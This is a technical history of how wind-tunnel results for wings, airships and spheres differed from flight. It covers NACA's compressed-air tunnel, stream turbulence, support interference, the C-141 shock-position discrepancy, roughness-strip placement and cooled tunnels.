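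Lift hardly depended on scale. With the aircraft tilted 6 degrees to the stream, the lift coefficient was 0.775 at the lowest pressure and 0.754 at the highest. Munk and Diehl found a noticeable change only near the maximum, where the lift coefficient was about 4% higher at full scale. Drag changed far more. At the same angle, its coefficient fell 26%, from 0.1075 to 0.0800. The best ratio of lift to drag, which determines how far an aircraft can glide from a given height, rose from 7.2 to 9.8. A designer relying on the test at normal pressure would have underestimated this ratio by more than a quarter.

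The fall in drag was also gradual. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the drag coefficients at each angle lay on a straight line, which means that

C_D ∝ Re^n

with an exponent n between −0.17 and −0.045, depending on the angle and on how detailed the scale model was. Munk and Diehl suggested −0.10 as a typical value. With that exponent, doubling the Reynolds number lowers the drag by about 7%, and a twentyfold increase lowers it by 26%. There was no sudden drop of the kind that Eiffel had found on a sphere, although at 18 degrees the drag fell by more than twice as much as at smaller angles. Munk and Diehl put this down to a change in the type of flow that was beginning there.

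The model in the first runs was simplified in the usual way, with no propeller and few small fittings. NACA then made 31 changes to bring it closer to the aircraft. Workers added an oil filler cap, control wires, bomb-rack supports and engine fins, hollowed out the cockpit and twisted the ends of the wires to imitate turnbuckles. The drag coefficients of the two versions at zero degrees were as follows.

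| Scale model | About 1 atmosphere | About 20 atmospheres | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 0.0701 | 0.0423 | 40% |
| Detailed | 0.0725 | 0.0539 | 26% |

The extra detail raised the drag by 3% at normal pressure and by 27% at the Reynolds number of flight. From the first result alone, an engineer might have decided that the detail wasn't worth the trouble. The small-scale results were therefore wrong about both the aircraft's drag and which of its parts mattered.

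Munk and Diehl could not fully explain the difference. They suspected that the drag of some of the added parts grew unusually fast with the Reynolds number, and recommended testing the main changes one at a time. They also thought that the struts and wires might cause much of the scale effect. The measurements on the simplified scale model fit this, because the drag coefficient fell by nearly the same amount, about 0.028, at every angle from −6 to 12 degrees. The drag of struts and wires should change little over that range, while the drag due to the wings' lift changes a lot.

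NACA had only incomplete flight measurements of the Messenger at the time. The detailed scale model agreed with them better than the simplified one did, and Munk and Diehl called its results substantially correct. This is some evidence that the tunnel worked as Munk had predicted, though it comes from a preliminary comparison for one aircraft. The British National Physical Laboratory also compared its results with those from the new tunnel in 1925, and the agreement gave the laboratory a good deal of confidence in using compressed air.

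### Wing sections of different thickness

The Messenger combined wings, wires, wheels and a fuselage, so its results could not show how scale affected each part. In *Characteristics of Propeller Sections Tested in the Variable Density Wind Tunnel*, Jacobs used simpler shapes: six wings with flat undersides that differed only in their greatest thickness, which ranged from 4% to 20% of the chord. He tested each at 1 and 20 atmospheres, which gave Reynolds numbers of about 170,000 and 3.5 million. The table gives results for four of the wings.

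| Thickness (% of chord) | Maximum lift coefficient, 1 atm | Maximum lift coefficient, 20 atm | Lowest drag coefficient, 1 atm | Lowest drag coefficient, 20 atm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.929 | 0.933 | 0.0096 | 0.0086 |
| 10 | 1.237 | 1.438 | 0.0225 | 0.0204 |
| 12 | 1.336 | 1.492 | 0.0292 | 0.0218 |
| 20 | 1.462 | 1.181 | 0.0503 | 0.0281 |

Drag fell or stayed the same at almost every angle, though the figures for the thinnest wing may be too low because Jacobs had mounted it differently. Maximum lift rose by 12 to 16% on the wings of moderate thickness and fell by 19% on the thickest. In an ordinary tunnel, the thickest wing had a maximum lift 9% higher than the 12%-thick wing, but at the higher Reynolds number its maximum was 21% lower. An engineer who used the ordinary tunnel only to rank these two wings by maximum lift would have ranked them in the wrong order.

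The thickest wing also stalled differently at the two pressures. At 1 atmosphere, its lift coefficient fell from 1.46 to about 0.73 when Jacobs raised the angle by another 1.5 degrees. At 20 atmospheres, the lift levelled off and then declined gently. Jacobs thought the flow over this wing was probably separating from the surface at every angle at the lower pressure.

Two other properties barely changed with scale, except on the thickest wing: the slope of the lift curve (the lift gained per degree of tilt) and the angle at which the wing gives no lift. On the 12% wing at zero degrees, for example, the lift coefficient was 0.400 at 1 atmosphere and 0.393 at 20. Jacobs could also calculate the angle of zero lift from the wing's shape, using a theory of Munk's that ignores friction. For the 12% wing, the theory gave −5.2 degrees and the tests gave −5.5. He judged the calculated angles and pitching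 moments accurate enough for most engineering work, although the slope of the lift curve differed noticeably from theory.

This pattern fits the role of the boundary layer. While the air stays attached to a wing, most of the lift comes from the pressure of air outside that layer. Drag depends on the layer itself, and maximum lift depends on when the layer separates from the wing. An engineer who knew which mechanism produced a coefficient could therefore reasonably guess whether the coefficient would change with scale.

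### The 78 wing sections

By the early 1930s NACA trusted the tunnel enough to use it for design data. Most wing sections then in use came, directly or indirectly, from tests at Göttingen, and others from tests in England. Jacobs, Ward and Pinkerton, in *The Characteristics of 78 Related Airfoil Sections*, pointed out that all these tests were at low Reynolds numbers. The shapes that did best in them might not be the best for full-size aircraft. The reversal between the thick and moderate propeller sections had shown that this could happen.

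Instead of collecting promising shapes, they generated a family. They noticed that two efficient sections, the Göttingen 398 and the Clark Y, were nearly alike once they had straightened the curved line that runs midway between the upper and lower surfaces and scaled both to the same thickness. They described the common shape with a formula. If x is the distance from the front edge and t the greatest thickness, both as fractions of the chord, the surfaces lie at a distance

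±y = (t/0.20) × (0.29690√x − 0.12600x − 0.35160x² + 0.28430x³ − 0.10150x⁴)

from the middle line. They then bent that line into two joined parabolas, which gives the wing its camber, or curvature. Four digits describe each result. The NACA 2315 section has a camber of 2% of the chord, which is greatest three tenths of the way back, and a thickness of 15%. The NACA 0012 has no camber and is 12% thick.

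Jacobs and colleagues built 68 members of the family and 10 supplementary shapes. They tested them between April 1931 and February 1932, all at about 20 atmospheres and a Reynolds number near 3 million. Because they held the Reynolds number fixed, differences between the wings came from their shapes, but the tests could not show how any wing would behave at another scale.

A Reynolds number of 3 million was enough for the Messenger but not for much larger or faster aircraft. A wing with a 10-foot chord at 200 miles per hour has a Reynolds number of nearly 19 million, about six times as high. Jacobs and colleagues wrote only that the tunnel's values were "approaching those of flight". Engineers still had to extrapolate for big aircraft, though over a shorter range than before.

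### What Munk assumed about the other errors

Compressed air removes only one difference between a tunnel and free flight. In a tunnel the scale model also rests on supports, stands close to walls and meets air that the fan has stirred. Munk saw that his proposal would hardly be worth the expense if these other differences caused errors as large as the one from viscosity, and he gave two reasons to think they didn't.

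The practical reason came from experiments at Göttingen, which tested wings in two tunnels over a wide range of Reynolds numbers. The tunnels differed in quality, and the older one was "exceedingly turbulent", yet most results at the same Reynolds number agreed well. Even the scattered results looked more orderly when plotted against the Reynolds number than against anything else.

Munk's theoretical reason began with compressibility. As the Mach number approaches zero, air smoothly approaches the behaviour of an incompressible fluid, so a small Mach number should have only a small effect. Friction, by contrast, stays strong close to the surface. Munk grouped the remaining errors with compressibility. They came from the supports, the walls, uneven pressure or speed, and turbulence in the stream, and for each of them "the error is small provided the cause is". He also expected these errors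 to be regular, so that engineers could correct for them and still compare tests.

He was partly right about the supports. Jacobs and Abbott measured the air forces on the struts and subtracted them, but usually neglected how the struts disturbed the flow over the wing. In *Airfoil Section Data Obtained in the N.A.C.A. Variable-Density Tunnel*, they later examined how support interference and other corrections affected the tunnel's results. The interference error was too large to ignore, but engineers could try to correct it.

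Turbulence was less safe to include in the list, and tunnels at equal Reynolds numbers later gave different results because of it. Munk's argument implies that the error disappears as the turbulence does, but not that a small amount of turbulence is harmless. At Göttingen, where Munk had trained, Wieselsberger had already cut the drag of a sphere by about half by stretching a mesh screen across the stream. Munk himself wrote that the slightest change in shape, smoothness or turbulence could switch some flows from one pattern to another, and that the pattern could even depend on whether the wing had just been at a larger or a smaller angle. He answered that a full-size aircraft at the same Reynolds number would be equally sensitive, so two apparently identical aircraft might fly differently. But a designer would still not know which pattern to expect in flight, and compressing the air did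 not make it less turbulent. In NACA's tunnel, the stream turned through 180 degrees twice on every circuit.

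## Why tunnels at the same Reynolds number still disagreed

Munk had listed stream turbulence, the unsteadiness in a tunnel's air before it reaches the scale model, among the errors that stay small as long as their cause is small. An international comparison soon tested this. In 1923 the British National Physical Laboratory began sending two airship models to laboratories around the world. According to Dryden, who worked at the US Bureau of Standards, the results from American tunnels varied by 50% from their mean. Differences in how the models were made could not explain this, because every tunnel tested the same two. In 1930 Dryden and his colleague Arnold Kuethe traced the differences to stream turbulence.

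### How turbulence changes the drag of an airship

Most of an airship's drag is skin friction, which depends heavily on whether the boundary layer is laminar or turbulent. The simplest example is a thin flat plate lying along the stream. Let C_f be the friction on one side of the plate, divided by the dynamic pressure and the area of that side. Standard formulas give

C_f = 1.328 / √Re (laminar over the whole plate)

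C_f = 0.455 / (log₁₀ Re)^2.58 (turbulent over the whole plate)

At a Reynolds number of 1 million, the first formula gives 0.0013 and the second gives 0.0045. Two tunnels at that Reynolds number could therefore measure friction that differs by more than a factor of three, if one kept the layer laminar and the other made it turbulent from the front edge. Most real cases fall in between.

The direction of the scale effect also differed between tunnels. In a very turbulent tunnel, the drag coefficient of an airship model fell as the Reynolds number rose. In a smoother tunnel, the coefficient was much lower, and at the higher Reynolds numbers it usually rose. The two formulas suggest why. In the turbulent tunnel, the boundary layer is turbulent almost from the nose, so the coefficient falls as in the second formula. In the smoother tunnel, the layer starts out laminar and the turbulent part spreads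 forward as the Reynolds number rises, so the coefficient increases from the laminar value towards the turbulent one. Turbulence affected both the height and the slope of the curves that engineers extended to estimate the drag of the full-size airship.

Dryden and colleagues later reported that differences in air-stream turbulence can change the drag of an airship model by a factor of 2, the drag of a sphere by a factor of 4 and the maximum lift of a wing by a factor of 1.3. The fluctuations that cause these changes are slight. In the Bureau's tunnel, the air speed at a point typically varied by only 0.85% of its average. Munk's rule fails here because a very small disturbance can determine where the boundary layer turns turbulent, and the drag then depends on the layer's behaviour and hardly at all on the size of the disturbance.

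### Spheres in tunnels and in free air

Comparing tunnels could not show which one best matched conditions in flight. Engineers needed measurements from the open air, and Bacon and Reid made some by dropping spheres from an aeroplane. A falling sphere speeds up until its drag equals its weight, so they needed to know only its weight and final speed. They used wax and wooden spheres and large rubber balls, and dropped them from 1,000 to 3,000 feet on days with almost no wind. They followed each fall with binoculars mounted on a device that recorded the angle of view at regular intervals.

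They calculated their published coefficients by dividing the drag by the dynamic pressure and the square of the diameter, d². The usual drag coefficient of a sphere uses the frontal area, πd²/4, instead of d², so multiplying their figures by 4/π, or about 1.27, converts them to the usual coefficient. The table compares three tests of 20-centimetre spheres.

| Test | Reynolds number | Published coefficient | Usual drag coefficient |
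|---|---|---|---|
| Falling through still air | 347,000 | 0.317 | 0.40 |
| In a tunnel, on a rear support | 330,000 | 0.072 | 0.09 |
| In the same tunnel, with one thin wire attached to the side | 330,000 | 0.152 | 0.19 |

The falling sphere had more than four times the drag of the sphere in the tunnel at almost the same Reynolds number. It had not yet gone through the drag crisis, while the sphere in the tunnel was already past it. The free-fall results were imprecise. Two wax spheres at Reynolds numbers between 570,000 and 590,000 gave converted drag coefficients of 0.23 and 0.35, although the second was still speeding up slightly when its fall ended. But scatter of this size can't account for a fourfold difference. Other NACA engineers towed spheres below an aeroplane and also found the drag crisis at a Reynolds number of about 375,000, higher than in any tunnel. Bacon and Reid concluded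 that no existing tunnel came close to the smoothness of the atmosphere.

The third row of the table shows another source of error, the sphere's support. The wire was less than half a millimetre thick, and its own drag was at most 3 to 4% of the total, yet attaching it to the sphere doubled the drag. A support spindle at right angles to the stream could multiply the drag by more than 2.5. Most earlier experimenters had held their spheres in one of these two ways, so supports as well as turbulence contributed to the disagreements.

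Engineers gauged a tunnel's turbulence by raising the air speed around a sphere until the sphere's drag coefficient fell to 0.3. They called the Reynolds number at that point the critical Reynolds number. In NACA's variable-density tunnel it was only 150,000, which indicated very turbulent air and was not far above the figure for Eiffel's tunnel in 1912.

The reading also depended on the size of the sphere. Clark Millikan and Arthur Klein at the California Institute of Technology found that larger spheres gave lower critical Reynolds numbers in the same tunnel. Bacon and Reid had predicted something like this in the early 1920s. For dynamic similarity, the eddies in the oncoming air must also be in proportion to the sphere. Doubling the sphere's diameter in the same tunnel halves the size of the eddies relative to the sphere.

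Dryden and colleagues tested this with five wire screens, ranging from a quarter-inch mesh to a 5-inch mesh made of rods an inch thick. They placed one screen at a time across the tunnel and measured the air behind it with hot wires. A hot wire is a very fine, electrically heated wire that cools when the air speeds up, so its voltage follows the fluctuations. With two such wires a distance y apart, they could measure the correlation R(y) between the fluctuations at the two places. It is 1 when the wires are together and falls towards 0 as they move further apart than the width of an eddy. The area under the curve,

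L = ∫₀^∞ R(y) dy

is a length that represents the size of the eddies. If u is the typical fluctuation in speed, U the average speed and D the diameter of the sphere, the critical Reynolds number depended on a single combination, which the British physicist G. I. Taylor had suggested:

(u/U) × (D/L)^(1/5)

Doubling the sphere's diameter multiplies this quantity by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, which has the same effect as making the fluctuations 15% stronger. At least two properties of a tunnel's turbulence therefore matter, its strength and its eddy size, and a single sphere test cannot separate them.

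### The case for adding turbulence

On a small scale model in smooth air, the boundary layer is mostly laminar where the full-size aircraft's is turbulent. Dryden wrote that anyone who hears about this problem first thinks of making the tunnel's air turbulent, as an easy way to imitate a high Reynolds number. Some engineers added that the atmosphere is itself turbulent. Supporters of several tunnels claimed that their air had exactly the turbulence of the atmosphere, because their results, extrapolated to full scale, had agreed with flight measurements in a few cases.

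Dryden rejected this claim for two reasons. The turbulence of the atmosphere varies greatly from place to place and from hour to hour, so a tunnel has no single value to match. And agreement with flight in a few cases is weak evidence, because two tunnels with very different errors can lead to the same full-scale figure. His example was an airship model, and some invented numbers make it concrete. Suppose that a turbulent tunnel gives a drag coefficient of 0.030, which falls in proportion to Re^(−0.15). Extended to a Reynolds number 20 times as high, the coefficient becomes

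0.030 × 20^(−0.15) = 0.019

A smooth tunnel gives a coefficient of 0.019 for the same model at the original Reynolds number. Because this value hardly changes with speed, the tunnel's engineers assume that it also holds at full scale. One tunnel's measurement is more than 50% higher than the other's, yet if the real airship's coefficient is 0.019, both laboratories can say that flight has confirmed their results.

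His more general objection was that turbulence in the airstream only superficially resembles a higher Reynolds number. "Laminar" and "turbulent" are rough labels, and turbulent layers differ in thickness, friction and the way speed varies within them. For example, when the layer is turbulent over the whole plate, the flat-plate formula gives a C_f of 0.0037 at a Reynolds number of 3 million and 0.0025 at 30 million. Disturbing the air at 3 million can make the layer turbulent as early as it would be at 30 million, but the friction will still be close to the value for 3 million, which is nearly 50% higher.

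Dryden also quoted practical arguments for smooth tunnels that Wieselsberger had made in 1925. Engineers often test full-size parts, such as radiators and pieces of landing gear, so the Reynolds number is already right and extra turbulence makes the answer wrong. They also need smooth air to calibrate instruments. And a screen can add turbulence to a smooth tunnel, but removing it from a turbulent one is much harder.

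Dryden's own attempt to remove the turbulence took 18 months. The Bureau's 54-inch tunnel, like most others, had a honeycomb, a grid of short tubes that straightens the air but also sheds eddies. Changing the size, shape and wall thickness of the tubes made little difference. Without a honeycomb, the air was usually very smooth, but frequent disturbances jerked the test sphere from one position to another, which made the tunnel impractical. Moving the honeycomb further upstream helped, because its eddies had more time to die away. Rebuilding the entrance also helped. Air now passed slowly through a honeycomb 10 feet across, then sped up through a narrowing passage into the test section. At least half of the improvement from the new entrance came from the extra distance between the honeycomb and the scale model.

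### The effective Reynolds number

By then, NACA's Langley laboratory had years of results from its turbulent variable-density tunnel, and it tried to correct for the turbulence. *Characteristics of the N.A.C.A. 23012 Airfoil*, by Jacobs and Clay, describes the method. Disturbed air makes the boundary layer turn turbulent early, so the flow in a turbulent tunnel roughly resembles the flow in smooth air at a higher Reynolds number. Jacobs and Clay called this higher number the effective Reynolds number of the test, and found it by multiplying the real Reynolds number by a "turbulence factor" for the tunnel.

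They would have liked to get this factor by comparing the maximum lift of wings in the tunnel and in flight, but they had too few flight measurements. They used NACA's full-scale tunnel, which had much smoother air, as an intermediate step. Tests of the Clark Y wing section in both tunnels gave a factor of 2.4 between them. Spheres in the full-scale tunnel and in flight then gave a factor of 1.1 for the full-scale tunnel itself. The factor for the variable-density tunnel was therefore

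2.4 × 1.1 = 2.64

and a test at a Reynolds number of 3.09 million had an effective Reynolds number of

3.09 million × 2.64 = 8.16 million

which was about right for a twin-engined airliner of the time flying near its minimum speed. Sphere tests gave a similar factor. Dividing the 375,000 of the towed spheres by the variable-density tunnel's 150,000, for example, gives 2.5.

The drag needed a second correction, for the reason that Dryden had given. Disturbed air could make the boundary layer turn turbulent where it would at 8.16 million, but the friction of the turbulent layer was still that of 3.09 million. Jacobs and Clay assumed that nearly all of a wing's drag at high speed was friction from a turbulent layer, and used Prandtl's theory of a flat plate to estimate the excess. The formula for a turbulent plate gives 0.00365 at 3.09 million and 0.00310 at 8.16 million. A wing has two sides,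 and its drag coefficient counts its area only once, so the excess is

2 × (0.00365 − 0.00310) = 0.0011

They subtracted this amount from the measured drag coefficient. The correction was large for a good wing. For example, NACA had originally published a minimum drag coefficient of 0.0083 for its 0012 section, and 0.0011 is 13% of that.

Jacobs and Clay checked the method by testing the new 23012 section in the variable-density tunnel and then, on a wing 36 feet long and 6 feet from front to back, in the full-scale tunnel. When plotted against the effective Reynolds number, the maximum lift in the two tunnels agreed reasonably well. This was a fairly easy test, since the factor came mainly from comparing the two tunnels on another wing of ordinary thickness. Drag was a harder test because the drag figures had not been used to set the factor, and the full-scale tunnel still gave somewhat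 lower values. Jacobs and Clay described both the factor and the 0.0011 as tentative, and suspected that the 0.0011 was too small.

### A second error behind the first

By 1939 the variable-density tunnel's drag figures looked too high even with these corrections, especially for thick wings. The full-scale tunnel and several European tunnels gave lower values. Jacobs and Abbott describe how NACA checked whether the effective Reynolds number was to blame. Engineers fixed strings to the surface of a 0012 wing so that the boundary layer would turn turbulent at the same place in both NACA tunnels. This made stream turbulence affect the result much less, but the tunnels still disagreed by more than a faulty turbulence correction could explain.

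Engineers at the full-scale tunnel could find drag by weighing the force on the wing or by measuring how much speed the air had lost in its wake. The two methods gave different answers, and the difference suggested that the supports were disturbing the air around the wing and adding drag, especially on thicker wings. Jacobs and Abbott looked for the same effect in the variable-density tunnel. They tested each wing on its usual struts, then on the struts plus a second set of supports (mainly wires at the wing tips), and finally on the second set alone. The first two tests showed how much drag the second set added. They subtracted this amount from the drag in the third test to get the drag of the wing without struts, then compared the result with the first test to find how much error the struts had caused.

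An earlier search for the struts' effect by the same method had been inconclusive, but with a better balance in the tunnel the effect was now easy to measure. As in the full-scale tunnel, it grew with the thickness of the wing. NACA had already reduced its figure for the 0012 section from 0.0083 to 0.0069, mostly by subtracting the 0.0011, and the correction for the struts lowered it again. The struts had probably caused part of the gap that Jacobs and Clay attributed to an inadequate friction correction.

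NACA had known that its published figures contained consistent errors, but had expected them to affect all wings about equally and so not change their ranking. This was nearly true for plain wings, whose best thickness changed only slightly. But the tunnel had exaggerated the penalty for making a wing thicker than the best value. This mattered to designers because a thick wing can gain more lift from flaps. With flaps, the best thickness for the 230 series, the family that includes the 23012, could rise to 12.5 or 13% of the chord.

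The corrected figures agreed well with the full-scale tunnel's results for three symmetrical wings, but not with a British compressed-air tunnel's results for the 0012 section. The British drag coefficients stopped falling at high Reynolds numbers, while NACA's kept falling. This was a serious problem for designers of large aircraft, who had to extend the curve beyond any tunnel's range. Jacobs and Abbott doubted that these or any other corrections would ever make the variable-density tunnel's results satisfactory, and said NACA planned to collect new data under better conditions.

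von Doenhoff and Abbott (1947), in *The Langley Two-Dimensional Low-Turbulence Pressure Tunnel*, give a later verdict on the effective Reynolds number. (This was Frank Abbott, while Jacobs's co-author was Ira Abbott.) The method seemed to work for the maximum lift of some types of wing section, but it did not correct drag satisfactorily. This makes sense physically. Disturbed air can delay separation, and so raise the maximum lift, much as a higher Reynolds number would, but drag also depends on the friction at every point of the surface.

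### Tunnels with smoother air

NACA's solution was a tunnel with both high pressure and smooth air. Nobody had shown that the methods for smoothing the air would work at high Reynolds numbers, so the laboratory first built a full-size version that ran only at normal pressure. The test section of this tunnel, finished in April 1938, was 7½ feet high but only 3 feet wide, and each wing reached from one wall to the other, so the air could not flow around the tips. This arrangement also allowed a much larger chord and so a higher Reynolds number. Upstream, the air passed through a honeycomb and fine screens in a chamber 21 feet square. Between the chamber and the test section, the area shrank more than nineteenfold, compared with only about fivefold in Dryden's rebuilt entrance.

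The first wing that NACA tested there, in June 1938, had a new low-drag shape meant to keep the boundary layer laminar for longer. Its drag coefficient was 0.0030, about half of what anyone had measured before on a wing of similar thickness. The engineers compared this value with the friction curves for laminar and turbulent layers and concluded that the layer was laminar over more than half of the surface. At a Reynolds number of 5 million, the flat-plate formulas give a coefficient for both sides together of 0.0012 if the layer is entirely laminar and 0.0067 if it is entirely turbulent, so a wing at 0.0030 must have a good deal of laminar flow.

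The variable-density tunnel could not have shown this. If its disturbed air made the layer turbulent near the front edge, friction alone would give a drag coefficient of about 0.0073 at a Reynolds number of 3.09 million. Subtracting the standard correction of 0.0011 would leave 0.0062, twice the value measured in smooth air. The correction could not recover the difference because it assumed a turbulent layer from the start. NACA's engineers had once thought the tunnel's turbulence might be desirable, since the moderately rough wings of the time would have largely turbulent layers in flight anyway. That was reasonable for those wings, but a tunnel that makes the layer turbulent on every shape hides the advantage of a shape that could have kept it laminar.

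The air in even the new tunnel was more turbulent than the atmosphere. The boundary layer could stay laminar up to a Reynolds number, based on its thickness, of about 5,000 in the tunnel, compared with 7,500 to 9,000 in flight. Spheres were not sensitive enough to measure the remaining turbulence. They had given about the same results in another Langley tunnel as in free air, yet tests of the 0012 wing showed that the other tunnel was more turbulent than the new one. Hot-wire measurements in January 1940 showed that the turbulence varied widely across the stream, and that the variations lined up with joints between sections of the honeycomb.

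The engineers decided to add more screens, but the wires of a screen can shed eddies of their own. In a small smoke tunnel they found that this began at about 3 feet per second for wires a tenth of an inch thick. What matters is the Reynolds number of the wire, so a wire 0.0065 inches thick should stay free of eddies up to about

3 × 0.1 / 0.0065 = 46 feet per second

At the tunnel's top speed, the air in the large chamber moved at only about 12 feet per second. In October 1940 NACA hung seven screens of this fine wire across the chamber, 3 inches apart, with the strips sewn together so that the seams barely disturbed the air. The turbulence fell to about a tenth of its previous level. It was now between 0.01 and 0.02% of the air speed, close to the smallest fluctuation the hot wire could detect.

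Adding the screens also markedly raised the Reynolds number at which another low-drag wing's drag coefficient began to increase. The wing was in the same condition in both tests, so part of the apparent scale effect had come from the tunnel's airflow, even though it was the smoothest of any tunnel NACA had yet built.

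## When the aircraft flew differently from the tunnel: the C-141 and the Space Shuttle

NACA's low-turbulence tunnels removed most of the error caused by disturbed air, but by the 1960s jet transports were cruising at Mach 0.75 (three quarters of the speed of sound) or faster. At such speeds a scale model has to match both the aircraft's Mach number and its Reynolds number, but engineers could usually match only the Mach number. The Lockheed C-141, a military transport, showed how large the resulting error could be.

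### The misplaced shock on the C-141

Air speeds up as it passes over the top of a wing, so some of it can exceed the speed of sound while the aircraft is still flying slower than sound. This supersonic region usually ends at a shock wave, a very thin sheet across which the air slows abruptly and its pressure jumps. If the shock moves back, the low-pressure region ahead of it gets longer, so the wing gains lift towards the rear and the nose tends to drop.

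*Wind-Tunnel-Flight Correlation of Shock-Induced Separated Flow* (Loving, 1966) compared pressures on the wing in the tunnel and in flight. At a Mach number near 0.75, with the air below the speed of sound everywhere on the wing, the two sets of pressures nearly matched. At 0.85, faster than the aircraft's normal cruise, they differed markedly. The air over the full-size wing reached about Mach 1.32, and the shock was about 20% of the chord further back than on the scale model. The tunnel tests had therefore underestimated how strongly the aircraft would pitch nose-down.

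Loving called the aircraft only a "cargo-transport airplane", but *Correlation of Data Related to Shock-Induced Trailing-Edge Separation* (Cahill and Connor, 1979) identifies it as the C-141. Cahill and Connor, who worked for Lockheed, point out that such errors are likely to be largest at high speed and high lift, the conditions that determine how strong the wing has to be. According to *Separation in transonic flow* (Elsenaar, 1997), there was a story that Lockheed had to put weights in the tail to balance the aircraft. Loving's report mentions no weights and presents the comparison as a caution to experimenters, but its graph of the two shock positions often appeared in reports that called for better tunnels.

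Tunnel tests sometimes matched flight even when a shock was present. Elsenaar also shows tunnel and flight measurements of pressure on the wing of the Bell X-1, the rocket aircraft that first broke the sound barrier, and the two agree reasonably well.

### How a boundary layer moves a shock

The boundary layer separates from a sphere because the pressure rises towards the rear. A shock produces a similar rise over a very short distance. A shock at right angles to air moving at Mach 1.32 raises the pressure by 87%.

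The air touching the wing is at rest relative to it, so the bottom of the boundary layer moves slower than sound even under a supersonic stream. Pressure changes cannot travel upstream through supersonic air, but they can through this slow strip. Elsenaar puts the strip's depth at about a third of a laminar boundary layer and a tenth of a turbulent one. The high pressure behind the shock spreads forward through the strip and thickens the boundary layer ahead of the shock. If the shock is strong enough, the boundary layer separates.

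A turbulent layer's thickness δ, as a fraction of the chord c, follows roughly

δ/c ∝ Re^(−1/5)

The C-141 measurements that Cahill and Connor collected ran from a Reynolds number of 3 million to 75 million. The boundary layer's thickness relative to the wing falls by a factor of 25^(1/5), or 1.9, over that 25-fold range, so the layer was almost twice as thick relative to the wing on the smallest test wing as in flight. A thicker layer separates more readily, and the separated air pushes the outer flow away from the wing, which moves the shock forward.

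Separation near a wing's trailing (rear) edge can move the shock, even if the shock is some distance ahead of it. Normally the pressure recovers towards the trailing edge. When the air separates there, the recovery is incomplete, and the shock has to move to where its pressure jump fits the flow on both sides. Cahill and Connor illustrate this with a test of a C-141 scale model that had vortex generators, small vanes that stir fast air into the boundary layer, at 70% of the chord. Although the vanes were behind the shock, it moved when they eliminated the separation at the trailing edge.

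In 1975 Lockheed tested half of a C-141 scale model at Reynolds numbers between those of the earlier tunnel tests and those of flight. Once engineers had allowed for the local angle of each part of the wing, the difference in Reynolds number accounted for the whole discrepancy. But the curves of separation against Reynolds number varied so much in shape that no simple extrapolation from low Reynolds numbers would have predicted the separation at high ones.

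Elsenaar thinks these jumps should not puzzle engineers. The flow behind the shock is separated on one side of a boundary and attached on the other, so two tests on opposite sides will give very different results. He recommends measuring how the boundary moves with the Reynolds number. When he plotted the maximum lift of a wing section this way, the trend was regular.

Cahill and Connor found a similar regularity. When they combined the Mach number with the speed or pressure of the air just ahead of the shock, the separation data for many speeds and angles fell onto one curve. Raising the Reynolds number shifted this curve without changing its shape, so an engineer could extrapolate the shift. Their first formula worked for the C-141 and the larger C-5, whose wings were fairly alike, but failed on a third wing of a different type. They had to add the position of the shock and a constant fitted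 separately at each place along the wing. Even then, the data from one of the third wing's three measuring stations scattered considerably.

### Moving the roughness strip

Tunnel engineers of the time normally made the boundary layer turbulent with a strip of grit near the front edge of the wing. This produced the right kind of layer but not the right thickness. Dryden made the same objection to turbulent tunnels.

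Engineers had an early warning from a test at Farnborough in England around 1950. Helen Gamble and Barry Haines first tested a wing section without a roughness strip, and its lift rose gradually with the Reynolds number. They then added a strip at 8% of the chord, which should have imitated a still higher Reynolds number, but the flow separated over the rear of the wing and much of the lift disappeared. Elsenaar recounts that this surprised engineers, who knew that laminar layers separate more easily than turbulent ones and believed that a higher Reynolds number always had favourable effects.

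Loving moved the strip back. The boundary layer ahead of the strip stays laminar and thin, and the turbulent layer behind it has less distance to grow. As he moved the strip from 7.5% to 50% of the chord, the shock moved back too. With no strip, the layer turned turbulent at about half the chord on average, and the shock reached practically the same position as in flight. Loving calculated that the boundary layer at the trailing edge then had the same relative thickness as the aircraft's. Near the cruising angle at Mach 0.85, the lift-to-drag ratio was about 20% higher without the strip than with it in the usual place.

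Blackwell (1969), in *Preliminary Study of Effects of Reynolds Number and Boundary-Layer Transition Location*, tested the method on a wing section from the T-33, a jet whose wing pressures NACA had measured in flight. He used a pressurised tunnel to vary the Reynolds number from 3 million to 16.8 million. At the top of this range, with the strip near the front edge, the pressures at Mach 0.8 agreed well with those from the aircraft at 19 million, so he could use these runs as a full-scale standard. At 3 million, with the strip in the same place, the shock was too far forward and the separation too severe. Moving the strip back to 40–45% of the chord brought the shock position, and the pressure and boundary layer at the trailing edge, into good agreement with the standard.

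A rough calculation gives nearly the same position. A turbulent layer on a flat plate thickens with about the 4/5 power of distance. If it starts at a fraction s of the chord, its relative thickness at the trailing edge is proportional to

(1 − s)^(4/5) × Re^(−1/5)

In Blackwell's full-scale runs, s was 0.05 and the Reynolds number was 16.8 million. For the same thickness at 3 million,

1 − s = 0.95 × (3 / 16.8)^(1/4) = 0.62

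so the strip belongs at about 38% of the chord. The laminar layer in front of the strip, which this estimate ignores, adds some thickness and moves the best position a little further back.

The method has several limits. The wing ahead of the strip must be perfectly smooth, or the layer turns turbulent too early. Even on a smooth wing, this happens if the pressure rises steeply near the front edge. The best position for the strip also varied with speed and angle, although Blackwell found that misplacing it by 5% of the chord moved the shock by only about 1%. If the strip was just in front of the shock, the laminar layer separated before reaching the strip, so on his wing section the strip could go no further back than about 50% of the chord. This is a serious restriction for a large aircraft, because by the flat-plate estimate, a test at a Reynolds number of 3 million would need the strip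 at nearly 60% of the chord to represent flight at 75 million.

An engineer also has to calculate the aircraft's boundary layer before deciding where to put the strip, so the test is no longer independent of theory. Blackwell's calculations assumed a flow without a strong shock or separation, yet they gave the right strip position when both were present, and he could not fully explain why. In the interim, Loving advised testing with the strip in several places, which would at least show how sensitive the result was to the boundary layer.

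### Cold tunnels

A more direct remedy was to raise the Reynolds number. Compressing the gas does this but puts a heavier load on the scale model, while cooling the gas raises the Reynolds number without the added load.

The speed of sound is proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature T, so at a fixed Mach number the air speed V is too. Density is proportional to p/T, where p is the pressure. For a scale model of a given size,

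Re ∝ ρV/μ ∝ (p/T) × √T / μ = p / (μ√T)

A standard approximation for the viscosity of air, with T in kelvins, is

μ ∝ T^(3/2) / (T + 110)

Cooling air from 300 K (27 °C) to 100 K (−173 °C) triples its density, reduces the speed needed to 0.58 of its former value and divides the viscosity by 2.66. The Reynolds number therefore rises by a factor of

3 × 0.58 × 2.66 ≈ 4.6

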